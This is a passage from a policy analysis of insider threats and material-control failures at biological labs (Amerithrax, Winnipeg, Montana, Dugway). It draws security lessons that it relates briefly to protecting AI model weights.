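Locked doors would not have prevented the best-known misuse of a pathogen from a US lab. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. The federal government concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID scientist fully authorized to enter the lab where he kept the bacteria. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, before prosecutors had sought an indictment, so no court tested the case against him. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's evidence.

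### The letters

Investigators recovered four envelopes. Two were postmarked 18 September 2001 and addressed to NBC News and the New York Post. The other two were postmarked 9 October and addressed to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one more probably reached a tabloid publisher in Florida, but nobody found it. Twenty-two people caught anthrax, half of them by inhaling spores, and five died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman whose post had probably picked up spores from other mail. The spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and mailrooms, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

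### The flask RMR-1029

The spores in the letters belonged to the Ames strain, which came from a Texas cow in 1981 and went to USAMRIID. Investigators found 15 US labs and three foreign ones that held the strain, and collected 1,070 samples from them. When technicians grew spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest. Scientists traced the differences to mutations, then tested the samples for four of those mutations. Only eight samples had all four, and lab records linked all eight to a single batch at USAMRIID, labelled RMR-1029.

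Ivins had made the batch in October 1997 for vaccine tests by combining spores from an Army facility in Utah with some of his own. He was its sole custodian and kept it in a walk-in cold room among hundreds of other flasks. In September and October 2001, 14 people could enter that suite. Since he made the batch, 131 people had had access to the suite and 246 to labs in a second building where he sometimes sent samples, though some people may be counted twice. Investigators also checked the staff of two outside labs that had received material. They say they ruled out everyone except Ivins.

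The inventory could not have revealed a theft, because Ivins kept it himself. Investigators later found 14 withdrawals that he had not recorded and an arithmetic error of 100 millilitres. In all, his record did not account for about 220 millilitres of a batch that had started at roughly a litre. His two technicians could not describe the flask. One thought the batch had run out, and the other thought she was making spores to top it up, so only Ivins could have noticed that some was missing. The institute's wider records were also unreliable, and it later found vials that its inventory did not list.

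### The night hours

Electronic records showed when each person entered and left the suite. The Justice Department added up the hours Ivins spent there on evenings and weekends in 2001.

| Period in 2001 | Ivins's off-hours time in the suite |
|---|---|
| January to July | 8 hours 48 minutes in total |
| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
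| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

From January to July, Ivins averaged about an hour and a quarter a month, so September's total was 25 times his usual level. Just before the first mailing, he spent more than two hours alone in the suite on each of three consecutive nights. Before the second mailing, he went in on eight consecutive nights and stayed about three hours or more on each of the last three. In his notebooks he recorded only checks on some mice, on the first five of those eight nights. He told investigators that he went there to escape a difficult home life. The government replied that his emails at the time described his home life as improving, and that he had not kept such hours during other difficult periods.

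The pattern is suspicious, but the extra hours were not confined to the days before the two mailings. The rise began in mid-August, before the attacks of 11 September that the letters invoked. The nights listed in the summary account for only about 11.5 of September's 31.5 hours. The other 20 hours could mean that he was preparing for longer, or that he had started working more evenings for some other reason.

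### What the scientific review disputed

The FBI asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review the laboratory evidence. Their committee reported in February 2011, and its chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated" (Associated Press, 2011). The committee did not contradict the finding that Ivins sent the letters.

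Labs had collected their own samples, and the committee found that the FBI's instructions "were not precise enough" to ensure a consistent procedure, according to Federal News Network's *One year after FBI closes Ivins case, doubts still linger*. This limited how much anyone could conclude from a match. The collection also depended on possible suspects cooperating, and the government says Ivins himself submitted questionable samples.

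The committee also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder, in a passage quoted by the blog emptywheel (2011). If the spores came from RMR-1029, someone must have taken a little and grown more from it. The Justice Department had already said the same, describing the powder as a "derivative growth" of the batch. The 220 missing millilitres are therefore less important, because a thief would have needed only a drop.

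More damagingly, the committee could not estimate how much time or skill the preparation had required. The government had ruled out other people partly because they lacked the expertise or had not spent long enough alone in the lab. This reasoning is weaker without a reliable estimate of the time and skill required.

The FBI answered that it had relied on a traditional investigation as well as on the science. Ivins maintained his innocence until his death, according to *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011). Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes and could not match the fibres on them or the photocopier the sender had used. *Insider Threats*, an academic book with a chapter on the case, concludes that he "probably" carried out the attacks, according to CISAC's *Insider threats often ignored*, and that is a fair summary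 of the evidence. Even someone who doubts the case against Ivins has reason to suspect an insider, because every stock of the Ames strain that investigators found descended from USAMRIID's.

### What the Army's checks missed

In 2009 the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a panel of nine experts, most of them psychiatrists, to study Ivins's sealed medical records. The judge wanted to know how the country could prevent such attacks, according to *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011). Gregory Saathoff, the psychiatrist who chaired this Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, had been an FBI consultant during the investigation, so the panel was not an independent test of the government's case. It released a redacted report in March 2011. The full version was still under seal in late 2023, according to Saathoff's 2023 talk, *Insider Threat Behaviors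 in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001*.

The panel found that Ivins already had a long psychiatric history when USAMRIID hired him in 1980. It said he would not have qualified for a "secret" clearance or had access to anthrax if the Army had known. CBS News' *Panel* reports that Ivins left this history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, but background investigators never interviewed her or read her records, even though he had signed several medical privacy waivers that allowed them to.

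Gustavson's *Risky Business* summarises a talk in which Ronald Schouten, a Harvard psychiatrist, gave more examples. Ivins had put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder on clearance forms, and nobody asked him why. His therapists had sent letters, but officials did not read them because of their "length and illegibility".

Besides a diagnosis, the records showed that Ivins had told his psychiatrists about burglaries he had not been caught for, according to *Lessons not learned* (Culp, 2013), an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Saathoff said that a therapist stopped treating Ivins in 2000 because she feared he might kill someone.

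The panel also blamed his colleagues for watching his condition get worse without reporting it. The panel's most vivid example, a black eye from a drunken fall, dates from his last months at the institute, after the letters, so it is weak evidence about whether colleagues could have spotted a danger beforehand. Before the letters, they knew him as an eccentric who juggled at children's parties.

An Army officer told reporters that the military granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters. By the spring of 2005, early genetic results pointed to his flask, yet he kept his access to the Ames strain until November 2007, when the FBI searched his house. His lawyer, Paul Kemp, argued that the delay showed how weak the evidence was, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Despite his demons, Ivins remained in high-security lab*. Investigators may also have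 been monitoring him covertly and not wanted to alert him.

These failures are real whether or not Ivins sent the letters. The panel also claimed that the Army could have prevented the attack by reading his records, but that is true only if he was the sender.

### Why the access logs raised no alarm

GAO's 15 perimeter controls could not have stopped Ivins, because he was an employee whose badge let him into the lab. His job also gave him the skill to make pure spores, the equipment to dry them and ordinary reasons to be in the suite at night.

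A background check searches existing records for disqualifying facts, and the police had no record of the burglaries. Even the federal check that began after the letters might have cleared him in 2001. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside scientists that advises the government, lists the grounds for refusal in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009). Mental illness counts only if an authority has formally ruled on the person's condition or committed them to an institution, so seeing a therapist does not count.

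The access logs recorded the change in Ivins's behaviour. The Justice Department called them "invaluable", but its summary gives no sign that anyone at the institute was checking them for unusual hours in 2001. To raise an alarm, someone would have had to work out each person's normal pattern, decide how large a change mattered and ask about it. A simple rule would have flagged Ivins in August, when his hours were nine times his monthly average. But when the average is only 75 minutes, a sick animal or one weekend experiment can also push someone's hours to several times that figure. Other researchers went in at odd hours too, and investigators found they had good reasons.

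The log recorded that Ivins was in the suite but not what he did there. A supervisor who asked him might have accepted an explanation about the mice. When investigators studied the same records years later, they knew which flask and which dates to look for.

Investigators could more easily rule out staff at a commercial lab in the Midwest that had received some of the batch. Forty-two people had entered the room where the lab kept it. The company billed every minute of lab time to a contract, and researchers worked side by side. Staff stayed late on only four nights, each time in a different pair. An employee would have found it very hard to spend hours drying spores unseen.

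In 2001, Fort Detrick had a good record of who entered its labs, but nobody reviewed it. An AI company at SL1 on RAND's scale could be in the same position, because SL1 calls for access logs but no defence against insiders.

### Reliability programmes and working in pairs

Before 2001, the select agent rules mostly covered shipping. In 2002, Congress extended them to anyone who possessed or used an agent, and required background checks. The FBI receives automatic notice when a cleared person is arrested, and by 2009 it was rechecking the names of all cleared people about every six months.

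Personnel reliability programmes came into biology from nuclear and chemical weapons work, where they were one part of a system called surety, along with physical security, safety and accounting for the material. The biological version became known as biosurety. As NSABB describes them, these programmes can include interviews with referees, psychological and drug tests, polygraphs, credit checks and medical record reviews, as well as the kind of continuing assessment and reporting that Tier 1 later required. The Army's programme for its own labs includes random drug tests. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assesses its microbiologists psychologically every year, according to Culp.

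Some people wanted a two-person rule to stop scientists working alone in labs. *How to fix biosecurity?* (Katsnelson, 2008) quotes the microbiologist Richard Ebright as saying that with this rule and video cameras in the labs, "in all likelihood the anthrax mailings would not have occurred". That is plausible if the government is right that Ivins was alone on every suspicious visit. Joan Nichols, who oversaw containment policy at the Galveston lab, thought that pairing would cause more problems than it solved because it could push researchers to rush. NSABB heard little support for the rule at its public consultation in April 2009, according to Imperiale's slides, *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability*.

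### Can screening predict misuse?

In May 2009 NSABB advised against a mandatory national reliability programme. It had found little evidence that the usual assessments could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to detect malicious intent. Credit checks seemed nearly meaningless for a workforce that ranged from graduate students to tenured professors.

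The board also feared harm to research. Talented scientists might choose other fields, and some of the work might move to countries with looser rules, which would slow vaccine development at home. Isolating these researchers from their peers might also make an insider attack more likely. NSABB preferred a "culture of responsibility", in which lab leaders know their staff well and colleagues feel able to report concerns.

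Insiders who intend harm are rare, which makes them even harder to predict. In 2008 about 14,000 scientists worked with these agents. Suppose that one of them intends harm, and that a test flags 90% of such people but also 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 700 innocent scientists, and each person flagged would have roughly a 1 in 800 chance of being the one who intends harm. These error rates are invented, but even a much better test would mostly flag innocent people.

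The anthrax investigation produced a false alarm. Many people reported Steven Hatfill, a former USAMRIID researcher, to the FBI. His work had given him access to the Ames strain, he understood how an attack by mail might work, and he had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic used against anthrax. Investigators eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the suites that held the flask, and the government paid him almost $6 million, according to Saathoff.

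Fewer than 1% of applicants failed the federal background check, and NSABB took this as a sign that labs were already screening out unsuitable people. This argument was weak, because the failure rate would also be low if the check's criteria were too narrow.

Culp also objected that NSABB had offered little evidence that its preferred culture of responsibility worked, although it demanded evidence that the alternatives did. He saw little sign that intrusive monitoring drove scientists away, and cited a Defense Science Board report that staff in nuclear weapons and electronic intelligence agencies widely accepted it. He argued that some false suspicion might be acceptable if a missed insider could cause mass casualties.

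NSABB also acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability. It finished its work nearly two years before the behavioural panel published. The panel drew on what Ivins had told his own psychiatrists rather than on a test score. The panel recommended that the military make consent to release medical records a condition of clearance. Reviewing existing records is a less ambitious task than predicting behaviour from a questionnaire.

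But the panel already knew whose records to examine, and one case doesn't show how many other scientists have told a therapist something alarming and never hurt anyone. Researchers who expect their employer to read their therapy notes may also say less in therapy or avoid it. Ivins confided in his psychiatrists even though he had signed waivers, but he may have assumed that nobody would use them.

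The case for continuing to assess people after they are hired is stronger. The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) observed that people accused or convicted in several major US espionage and terrorism cases had already passed their initial screening. A person's circumstances also change over a 27-year career like Ivins's.

The Tier 1 rules of 2012 were a compromise. NSABB had recommended either shortening the select agent list or ranking its entries by risk, and the rules ranked them. They made suitability assessments compulsory for Tier 1 labs but let each lab choose its method. Culp complained that the official guidance listed worrying signs without explaining how to weigh them or suggesting a role for mental health professionals. The guidance's examples of insiders were an impostor, a victim of coercion and someone reacting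 to a major life event, none of whom resembled a man with decades of grievances. Ebright had urged regulators to require video monitoring, a two-person rule and psychological assessments for work with the most dangerous pathogens, but the final rule required none of them.

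## Staff under suspicion at the Winnipeg and Montana labs

Ivins kept his access to anthrax for more than two years after genetic results first pointed to his flask. Managers at two other BSL-4 labs have since had to decide what to do about scientists under suspicion, and no court has tried either case. Two researchers at the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg kept full access for more than ten months after their employer first gave their names to Canada's intelligence service. In 2026, managers at the Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Hamilton, Montana, apparently acted within two days.

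### From first concern to dismissal in Winnipeg

The Public Health Agency of Canada runs the Winnipeg lab. Xiangguo Qiu joined it as a research scientist in 2003, and her husband, the biologist Keding Cheng, followed in 2006. Both were Canadian citizens originally from China. In May 2018 Qiu shared a national innovation award for discovering an Ebola treatment that became the drug ZMapp.

The agency dismissed them both in January 2021. The government defied four parliamentary orders for the files and went to court to block their release, then published redacted documents in February 2024. A committee of MPs questioned officials and set out a chronology in the House of Commons of Canada's *The Nexus Between Science and National Security in Canada* (2024).

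| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2018 | The Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) briefs the agency's security staff on insider threats, and the agency names Qiu and Cheng to CSIS |
| 27 September 2018 | The agency's security division learns that a Chinese patent lists Qiu as an inventor |
| 12 October 2018 | A visiting technician tries to leave the lab with ten tubes |
| 31 October 2018 | Cheng and a visitor try to leave with two Styrofoam containers |
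| 11–12 December 2018 | The agency's president hears of the allegations and approves a fact-finding investigation |
| 27 January 2019 | Cheng enters the building with another employee's passcode |
| 23 March 2019 | Presidia Security Consulting, a private firm, reports its findings and recommends a formal investigation |
| 31 March 2019 | The lab ships live Ebola and Henipah viruses to Wuhan |
| 24 May 2019 | The agency tells the federal police about possible policy breaches |
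| 5 July 2019 | Police escort Qiu and Cheng out, and the agency sends them home on paid leave |
| 20 August 2020 | The agency suspends their security status |
| 19–20 January 2021 | The agency revokes their clearances and dismisses them |

Many of the findings concerned outside work that Qiu had not declared. She had one CV for Chinese readers and another in English, and the English one omitted several posts in China, including a visiting professorship she had held since April 2016 at an institute of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences. She had also applied, through the Wuhan Institute of Virology, to the Thousand Talents Program, which offers researchers abroad money and lab space in return for passing knowledge to China. In March 2017 the agency approved a trip to Beijing, during which Qiu also gave a talk in Wuhan. She later acknowledged that the Wuhan institute had paid and that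 the agency had not known.

Cheng had filled in a form for a similar provincial programme in 2013, but CSIS could not tell whether he submitted it. In May 2018 someone in China couriered him vials of mouse protein labelled as kitchen utensils.

Some of Qiu's ties were public. In October 2016, almost two years before the agency raised her name, she published a paper with a Chinese major-general. A lab that relies on staff to declare their outside work won't learn what they hide, but a search of Qiu's publications would have found part of hers.

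The technician who tried to leave with the tubes came from the Wuhan institute and worked under Qiu. He said the tubes were going to the University of Manitoba, which was plausible because the agency had brought him in through that university. Cheng insisted the Styrofoam containers were empty. The agency's security officer heard about both incidents, but the committee's account does not establish what the tubes held or whether the containers were empty. The lab had some reason to worry, because in 2009, according to Todayville, a former researcher had reached the US border with 22 stolen vials hidden in a glove in his car.

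### Visitors without escorts

Restricted visitors to the lab were supposed to stay with an escort. In February 2019 a guard told Presidia that more of them had been going unescorted since October. When the technician tried to leave with the tubes, two restricted visitors were with him, along with a student who held a security clearance and may have been the escort.

Until July 2022, any employee with a secret clearance and approved access to the building could sign in a restricted visitor, so a scientist who wanted help in the lab could also vouch for the person providing it. Escorting is tedious for someone with experiments to run, and one host cannot stay with three visitors in three different rooms.

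Escorting visitors also does not protect a lab against the host. CSIS concluded that Qiu herself had given at least two employees of a Chinese institution access to the lab. If she was the risk, having her escort them would not have made their visits any safer. Screening had not stopped the technician either, since he had received a secret clearance two months before he started.

According to the House of Commons of Canada, senior lab managers and the agency's security directorate must now approve each restricted visitor. This means the person who wants to bring in a visitor isn't the one who decides. It doesn't ensure that anyone stays with the visitor afterwards.

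Door records had helped investigators at Fort Detrick because each entry could be traced to one person. When Cheng used a colleague's passcode, the log would have shown the colleague entering instead of him. The committee's timeline does not show how he got the code. He used it five weeks after the fact-finding investigation had begun, and he kept his access for another five months.

### The approved shipment to Wuhan

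On 31 March 2019 the lab sent live samples of Ebola and Henipah viruses (the group that includes Nipah) to the Wuhan institute's BSL-4 lab on an Air Canada passenger flight. Qiu had started the process and was the main contact with Wuhan, but the lab and the agency had both authorised the transfer. Officials told the committee that it complied with the law and the biosafety rules.

Matthew Gilmour, then the lab's scientific head, said he had been less concerned about Qiu than about the recipient, a lab he did not know well. He had asked for due diligence, which at the time meant assurances about matters such as biosafety. Richard Fadden, a former director of CSIS, thought the shipment should not have happened.

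Presidia had delivered its report eight days earlier, and the agency's president had known of the allegations since December. So the agency knew Qiu was under investigation when it sent dangerous viruses to a partner she had proposed. Heather Jeffrey, the agency's president in 2024, said that much of the evidence against the pair emerged later, and that in hindsight the agency would have looked at decisions about their work sooner. A similar shipment would now face two more layers of review.

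### What CSIS concluded and how the scientists answered

Presidia examined allegations that Qiu had breached government policy by failing to protect government information, passing some of it to unauthorised people, breaking the rules on restricted visitors and letting herself be named on a foreign patent without approval.

In the summer of 2020, CSIS went further and concluded that Qiu had already acted in ways that threatened Canada's security, disclosed sensitive information and told its interviewer "outright lies". It made a weaker finding about Cheng, judging that he might act against Canada's security or disclose sensitive information if he returned to the lab.

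Qiu said her Wuhan post was honorary. She also said she had visited a Chinese vaccine company to discuss its vaccine. The company had paid for the trip, which she had described as a family trip. When an interviewer asked what she would do if the Chinese government approached her, she replied "Well, it depends", according to Blacklock's Reporter's *Scientists Hid China Contacts*. Western Standard reports that both scientists denied any contact with the Chinese military, a denial that is hard to reconcile with Qiu's 2016 paper. In August 2020 they filed grievances alleging that the investigations were unfair and broke their collective agreement. The agency rejected the grievances the next month.

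By 2024 the pair had reportedly moved to China. The police investigation was still open, and there were no reports of criminal charges against either of them.

### The 113 tubes at Detroit airport

The Montana case began on 25 January 2026, when two researchers from the Rocky Mountain Laboratories landed in Detroit after nine days in the Republic of Congo. Vincent Munster, a Dutch virologist, heads a section at the laboratories, and Claude Kwe, a research fellow from Cameroon, works for him. Their employer, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had sent them to study an mpox outbreak. Customs officers chose Kwe for a second inspection before they knew he was travelling with Munster. They found 113 small tubes in Styrofoam coolers inside a large black case.

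The FBI agent Robert Holbrook (2026) gives the government's account in *Criminal Complaint*. Munster told the officers that the case held diagnostics and testing equipment, and he denied carrying any biological samples. When they asked for documents, he said they were on his laptop, "but you won't need them". He later wrote a list of ingredients for a commercial mpox test. Kwe also said that the case contained only diagnostics.

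By June the FBI had tested 20 of the 113 tubes. Seventeen held deactivated mpox virus, which can no longer reproduce or cause disease. One held chickenpox virus, and two held only human DNA.

Clade I, one of the two main branches of the mpox virus, is a select agent. The select agent rules stop applying once a lab has killed the virus by a validated method and confirmed that none of it still grows. The scientist in charge must then sign a certificate giving the method and date, and a copy must accompany the material whenever it moves. A customs officer can't tell live virus from dead by looking at a tube, so the certificate is the main evidence available at an airport, although several scientists have called a missing one a paperwork problem.

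On 2 June prosecutors announced charges of conspiracy to import goods contrary to law and of making false statements. The case rested on a criminal complaint, which is only an accusation. The Justice Department explained in another Detroit case that felony charges cannot go to trial on a complaint and that prosecutors must first decide whether to seek an indictment. As of late July 2026, nobody had reported an indictment, a plea or a dismissal. Kwe's lawyer said his client was presumed innocent and that the lawyer would wait for further proceedings before commenting.

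### The whistleblower's account

In May the White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against taxpayer-funded animal testing, publicised an anonymous letter about the case. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana repeated its allegations in a letter to the health department's inspector general, which his office published as *Sheehy Calls for HHS Investigation into Alleged Misconduct by Rocky Mountain Laboratories* (2026). The whistleblower alleges that on 26 January, the day after the airport stop, managers let Munster and his associates come and go in the BSL-4 building "completely unsupervised and unrestricted". On 27 January managers restricted three people's access, and one of Munster's associates later regained full access.

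Reporters found that Munster lost access to his lab soon after the January stop, but the anonymous letter is the only source for the free movement on 26 January. It is also unclear when the lab's managers learned what had happened in Detroit.

Sheehy asked the inspector general to review background checks, clearances and the way NIH handles employees under investigation. He also asked about two incidents in which damaged protective equipment may have exposed staff to Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever. Those are biosafety matters and have little to do with vetting. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists the criminal case among its enforcement actions, under the title *Feds charge foreign nationals working at the National Institutes of Health* (2026). That entry is a notice of the charges and doesn't show that the vetting review he requested has begun.

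### Is the prosecution political?

Many of Munster's colleagues think so. In *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them* (Houghton and Allen, 2026), a dozen scientists said that any offence seemed to be over paperwork and had endangered nobody. Daniel Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, said inactive samples posed no risk. He remembered reprimands for missing documents but no arrests. Philip Stewart, who recently retired from the Montana lab, said that if it had not been Munster "it would have been someone else".

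The timing gives them some support. The campaign group publicised the letter in early May, and a far-right activist who has influence with the president then asked why the two men were not in prison. Sheehy wrote to the inspector general on 26 May, and prosecutors announced the charges a week later. Federal officials had also recently arrested a former aide to Munster's former boss, Anthony Fauci, and cut off funding to a prominent coronavirus researcher.

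But customs officers stopped the two men in January, months before the campaign over the letter, so politics is a poor explanation for how the case began. It may still explain why prosecutors chose charges over a reprimand.

The dispute about the word "diagnostics" is harder to settle. Several scientists told Houghton and Allen that the samples were probably for developing diagnostic tests, and Munster's lab has published work on using inactivated mpox in such tests, according to Missoula Current. The word may therefore have been a loose description rather than a lie. But if the FBI's account is accurate, Munster also denied having any biological samples, which a loose description would not explain. The mixture of mpox, chickenpox and human DNA also looks more like material from patients than a manufactured kit.

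Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, released older emails in the committee's *New Documents Show Years of Warnings and Workarounds* (2026) to argue that Munster's team had long treated shipping rules as negotiable. Some of this evidence is weak, including a virus shipment that other NIH staff had mislabelled and sent to another lab. The most relevant exchange dates from December 2021, when Munster planned to import a coronavirus sample without NIH's shipping office. An official warned him that this could lead to a "congressional inquiry" and noted that the Montana lab had no approved shipping procedures on file. If the lab had left its staff without a procedure, it was partly at fault.

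### How long each lab took to remove access

The delay depends heavily on which event counts as the first warning.

| Lab | First warning | Access removed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnipeg | August 2018: agency names the pair to CSIS | 5 July 2019 | 308 to 338 |
| Winnipeg | 27 September 2018: security division learns of the patent | 5 July 2019 | 281 |
| Winnipeg | 11 December 2018: agency's president hears of the allegations | 5 July 2019 | 206 |
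| Winnipeg | 23 March 2019: Presidia recommends a formal investigation | 5 July 2019 | 104 |
| Montana | 25 January 2026: customs officers stop the two men | 27 January 2026 (alleged) | 2 |
| Montana | December 2021: official warns Munster about shipping | 27 January 2026 (alleged) | About 1,500 |

The fairest starting points are August 2018 for Winnipeg and January 2026 for Montana, because an argument over a courier in 2021 was no reason to lock a scientist out. Measured from those dates, Winnipeg took more than 150 times as long as Montana. But Montana's managers were reacting to a federal stop at an airport, a single event that was hard to ignore. Winnipeg's managers had a patent, some tubes and a borrowed passcode, spread over several months, and each might have had an innocent explanation. The difference in speed therefore doesn't show that Montana had better procedures.

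Even two days may be too long to let someone under suspicion keep access to model weights. At the connection speed in RAND's example, that person could copy a two-terabyte model about ten times in 48 hours.

### Why the delay arises

Fairness to staff explains part of the delay. Fadden told the House of Commons of Canada that labour rules and Canada's charter of rights would have slowed the agency down, and Jeffrey said it had to act on "evidence rather than allegations". She was responding to a concern that all Chinese Canadian researchers could come under suspicion if managers treated ties to China as proof of disloyalty. The FBI's pursuit of Steven Hatfill after the anthrax letters had shown how mistaken suspicion can harm a person.

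But an employer needs less proof to suspend someone's badge than to dismiss them. The agency sent Qiu and Cheng home on full pay three days before the formal investigation began, and it could probably have done so in March, when Presidia recommended that investigation. Fadden thought managers should have restricted the pair's physical access earlier. A lab could suspend access automatically after certain events, such as an unexplained attempt to remove material or the use of someone else's passcode. Managers would then not have to accuse anyone, and the rule would apply to every employee regardless of background.

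Even a temporary suspension is a serious loss when expertise is scarce. Few people can do BSL-4 work, and fewer have helped to discover an Ebola drug, as Qiu did. No witness said that the agency had kept Qiu in the lab because it needed her, so her value is at most a likely influence on that decision. The loss is easier to see in Montana, where Munster, who has studied Ebola extensively, was locked out while an epidemic of the virus spread in Africa. Houghton and Allen report that doctors in the Democratic Republic of Congo lacked diagnostic tests until recently.

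In Winnipeg the larger problem was that scientists and security officials answered to different people, and each had a reason to let someone else decide whether to remove the pair. Gilmour, who ran the science, did not consider the lab insecure, because neither CSIS nor the agency had told him to remove them. CSIS at first regarded the concerns as administrative. Presidia could investigate breaches of policy but not assess a threat to national security, and CSIS could not share its methods with a private firm.

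CSIS reopened Qiu's security screening on 10 June 2019, and police removed both scientists 25 days later. CSIS director David Vigneault told the committee that some of his staff considered the process "fairly expeditious", perhaps because they were counting from June. But CSIS had first received the names in August 2018. Fadden blamed a culture in which health and science departments gave security little attention, and faulted CSIS for classifying its warnings so heavily that other departments struggled to understand them. The lab has since set up a science security committee and tightened its rules on outside affiliations. Fadden wanted one named person to be responsible for making sure staff carry out such measures.

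## Live samples, forgotten vials and discarded equipment

In Winnipeg and Montana, managers worried about what particular people might carry out of the building. Labs have also sent out or lost track of dangerous material without any intruder or suspect being involved. An Army lab shipped live anthrax that it believed was dead for about a decade. Government scientists forgot vials of smallpox in a cold room, and another Army lab found more than 9,000 vials that weren't listed in its database. Two federal departments sold export-controlled lab equipment without flagging it.

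### Live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground

Researchers developing defences against anthrax often need the bacterium's spores, but not live ones. Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, supplied such spores to government and commercial labs. Its Life Sciences Division killed them in batches with gamma radiation, tested each batch for survivors and issued a "death certificate". The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) counted 86 batches between 2004 and 2015.

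In May 2015 a commercial lab in Maryland tested a shipment from Dugway and found live anthrax spores, according to PBS's *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*. Dugway still had 33 of the 86 batches. It retested them with a procedure the CDC had just developed and found live spores in 17. Over 12 years, samples from those 17 batches had gone to 194 labs in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. GAO later put the number of shipments at 575.

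The true totals may be higher, because Dugway no longer had the other 53 batches to retest. If spores had survived in the same proportion of those, about 27 more batches would have been live.

Officials monitored 21 people, 15 of them Defense Department employees, according to Defense One's *You're Safe-ish from Anthrax, For Now* (2015). The Army concluded that the shipments had not put the public at risk because the concentrations were low and other safeguards had worked.

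### How the killing and testing steps failed

The Defense Department appointed a committee, which reported in July 2015. According to Inside Defense, the committee could not identify a single root cause but found flaws in three stages of the work: the radiation dose, the test for surviving anthrax and the precautions against contamination. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that the committee considered the failure to detect surviving anthrax the crucial misstep.

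A given dose of radiation kills a fixed proportion of the spores rather than a fixed number, so a dose that works on a small batch can fail on a large one. To use invented figures, suppose a dose kills all but one spore in 100 billion. A batch of 10 billion would have 0.1 survivors on average, so about nine batches in ten would have none. A batch of a trillion would have about ten survivors. The Army found that its labs had based their procedures on limited data about the concentration of spores and how well different strains resist radiation. Dugway may have been especially exposed to this error because it was the only Defense Department lab that produced such material on a large scale for outsiders.

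Testing spores for survivors uses them up, so a lab can test only part of a batch it plans to ship. If it tests a fraction *f* of a batch containing *k* live spores, and every live spore in that part grows, the chance of missing them all is (1 − *f*)^*k*. The table gives this chance for some example values.

| Live spores in the batch | Lab tests 5% | Lab tests 10% | Lab tests 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
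| 1 | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 8% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |

If ten spores in a batch survived, a lab that tested 5% of the batch would wrongly certify it as dead about 60% of the time. The Army concluded from this arithmetic that proving a batch has no live spores is a "statistically unattainable requirement". By law, a lab that holds anthrax spores must register with the government unless every spore is dead.

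Bad luck in sampling alone probably does not explain Dugway's results. The CDC's retest found live spores in half the batches, and unless it used much larger samples, the same bad luck should have hidden many of them again. The CDC's procedure may have been better at getting damaged spores to grow. Spores may also have repaired their DNA in storage, since Dugway had irradiated some batches as much as ten years earlier, or live spores may have got into the samples after irradiation. In August 2015 the Army's investigators found contamination outside the primary containment in one Dugway lab, which led the CDC to suspend the division's registration, but this does not establish that earlier batches were contaminated the same way.

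### Were Dugway's staff to blame?

The July committee thought staff had apparently followed their own protocols. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, called the episode "a massive institutional failure", according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

Five months later, the Army's investigators were harsher, describing a "culture of complacency" at Dugway since at least 2008. Staff did not always follow the rules, and managers played down earlier mishaps, including some with shipments to customers. The investigators also found that some staff had "manipulated and carelessly generated" documents, including death certificates. They named 12 people the Army should consider holding accountable: five leaders, four people with oversight duties and three technicians.

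The Army's account of how people behaved is probably more reliable, because its team went to Dugway to look for individual fault, whereas the committee reviewed procedures across several labs. But the investigators could not say that better conduct would have prevented the shipments, because a conscientious technician using a weak test would also have signed false certificates. The Army made 35 recommendations. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) found progress on them, but also found that the department still needed to manage its programme better.

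### What the word "inactivated" switched off

Every later control depended on Dugway's certificate. Live anthrax has to stay in a registered lab, behind barriers, with cleared staff and an inventory, but material certified as dead needs none of these protections. Some recipients may have had them for other work, but nothing required it. One false certificate could therefore bypass all the layers at once, as the single badge did in the earlier calculation about doors. The Maryland lab exposed the problem because it tested a sample instead of relying on the certificate.

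The CDC had made a similar mistake in June 2014, in the incident that might have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. According to HSToday, a BSL-3 lab used a method that may not have killed the bacteria, then passed the samples to labs with less protection, where researchers did not know the bacteria might be alive. The BSL-3 lab's scientists had not followed an approved written plan, and the CDC had no standard procedure for documenting that an agent was dead.

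The select agent rules now require labs to validate the method they use to kill a pathogen, as well as issue a certificate. The validation matters more, since every batch from Dugway already had a certificate.

The Army also suggested that regulators consider exempting amounts of live material too small to infect anyone. This proposal is reasonable for safety but poor for security, because a thief could grow more from a few spores.

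### Why nobody knows how often this happened

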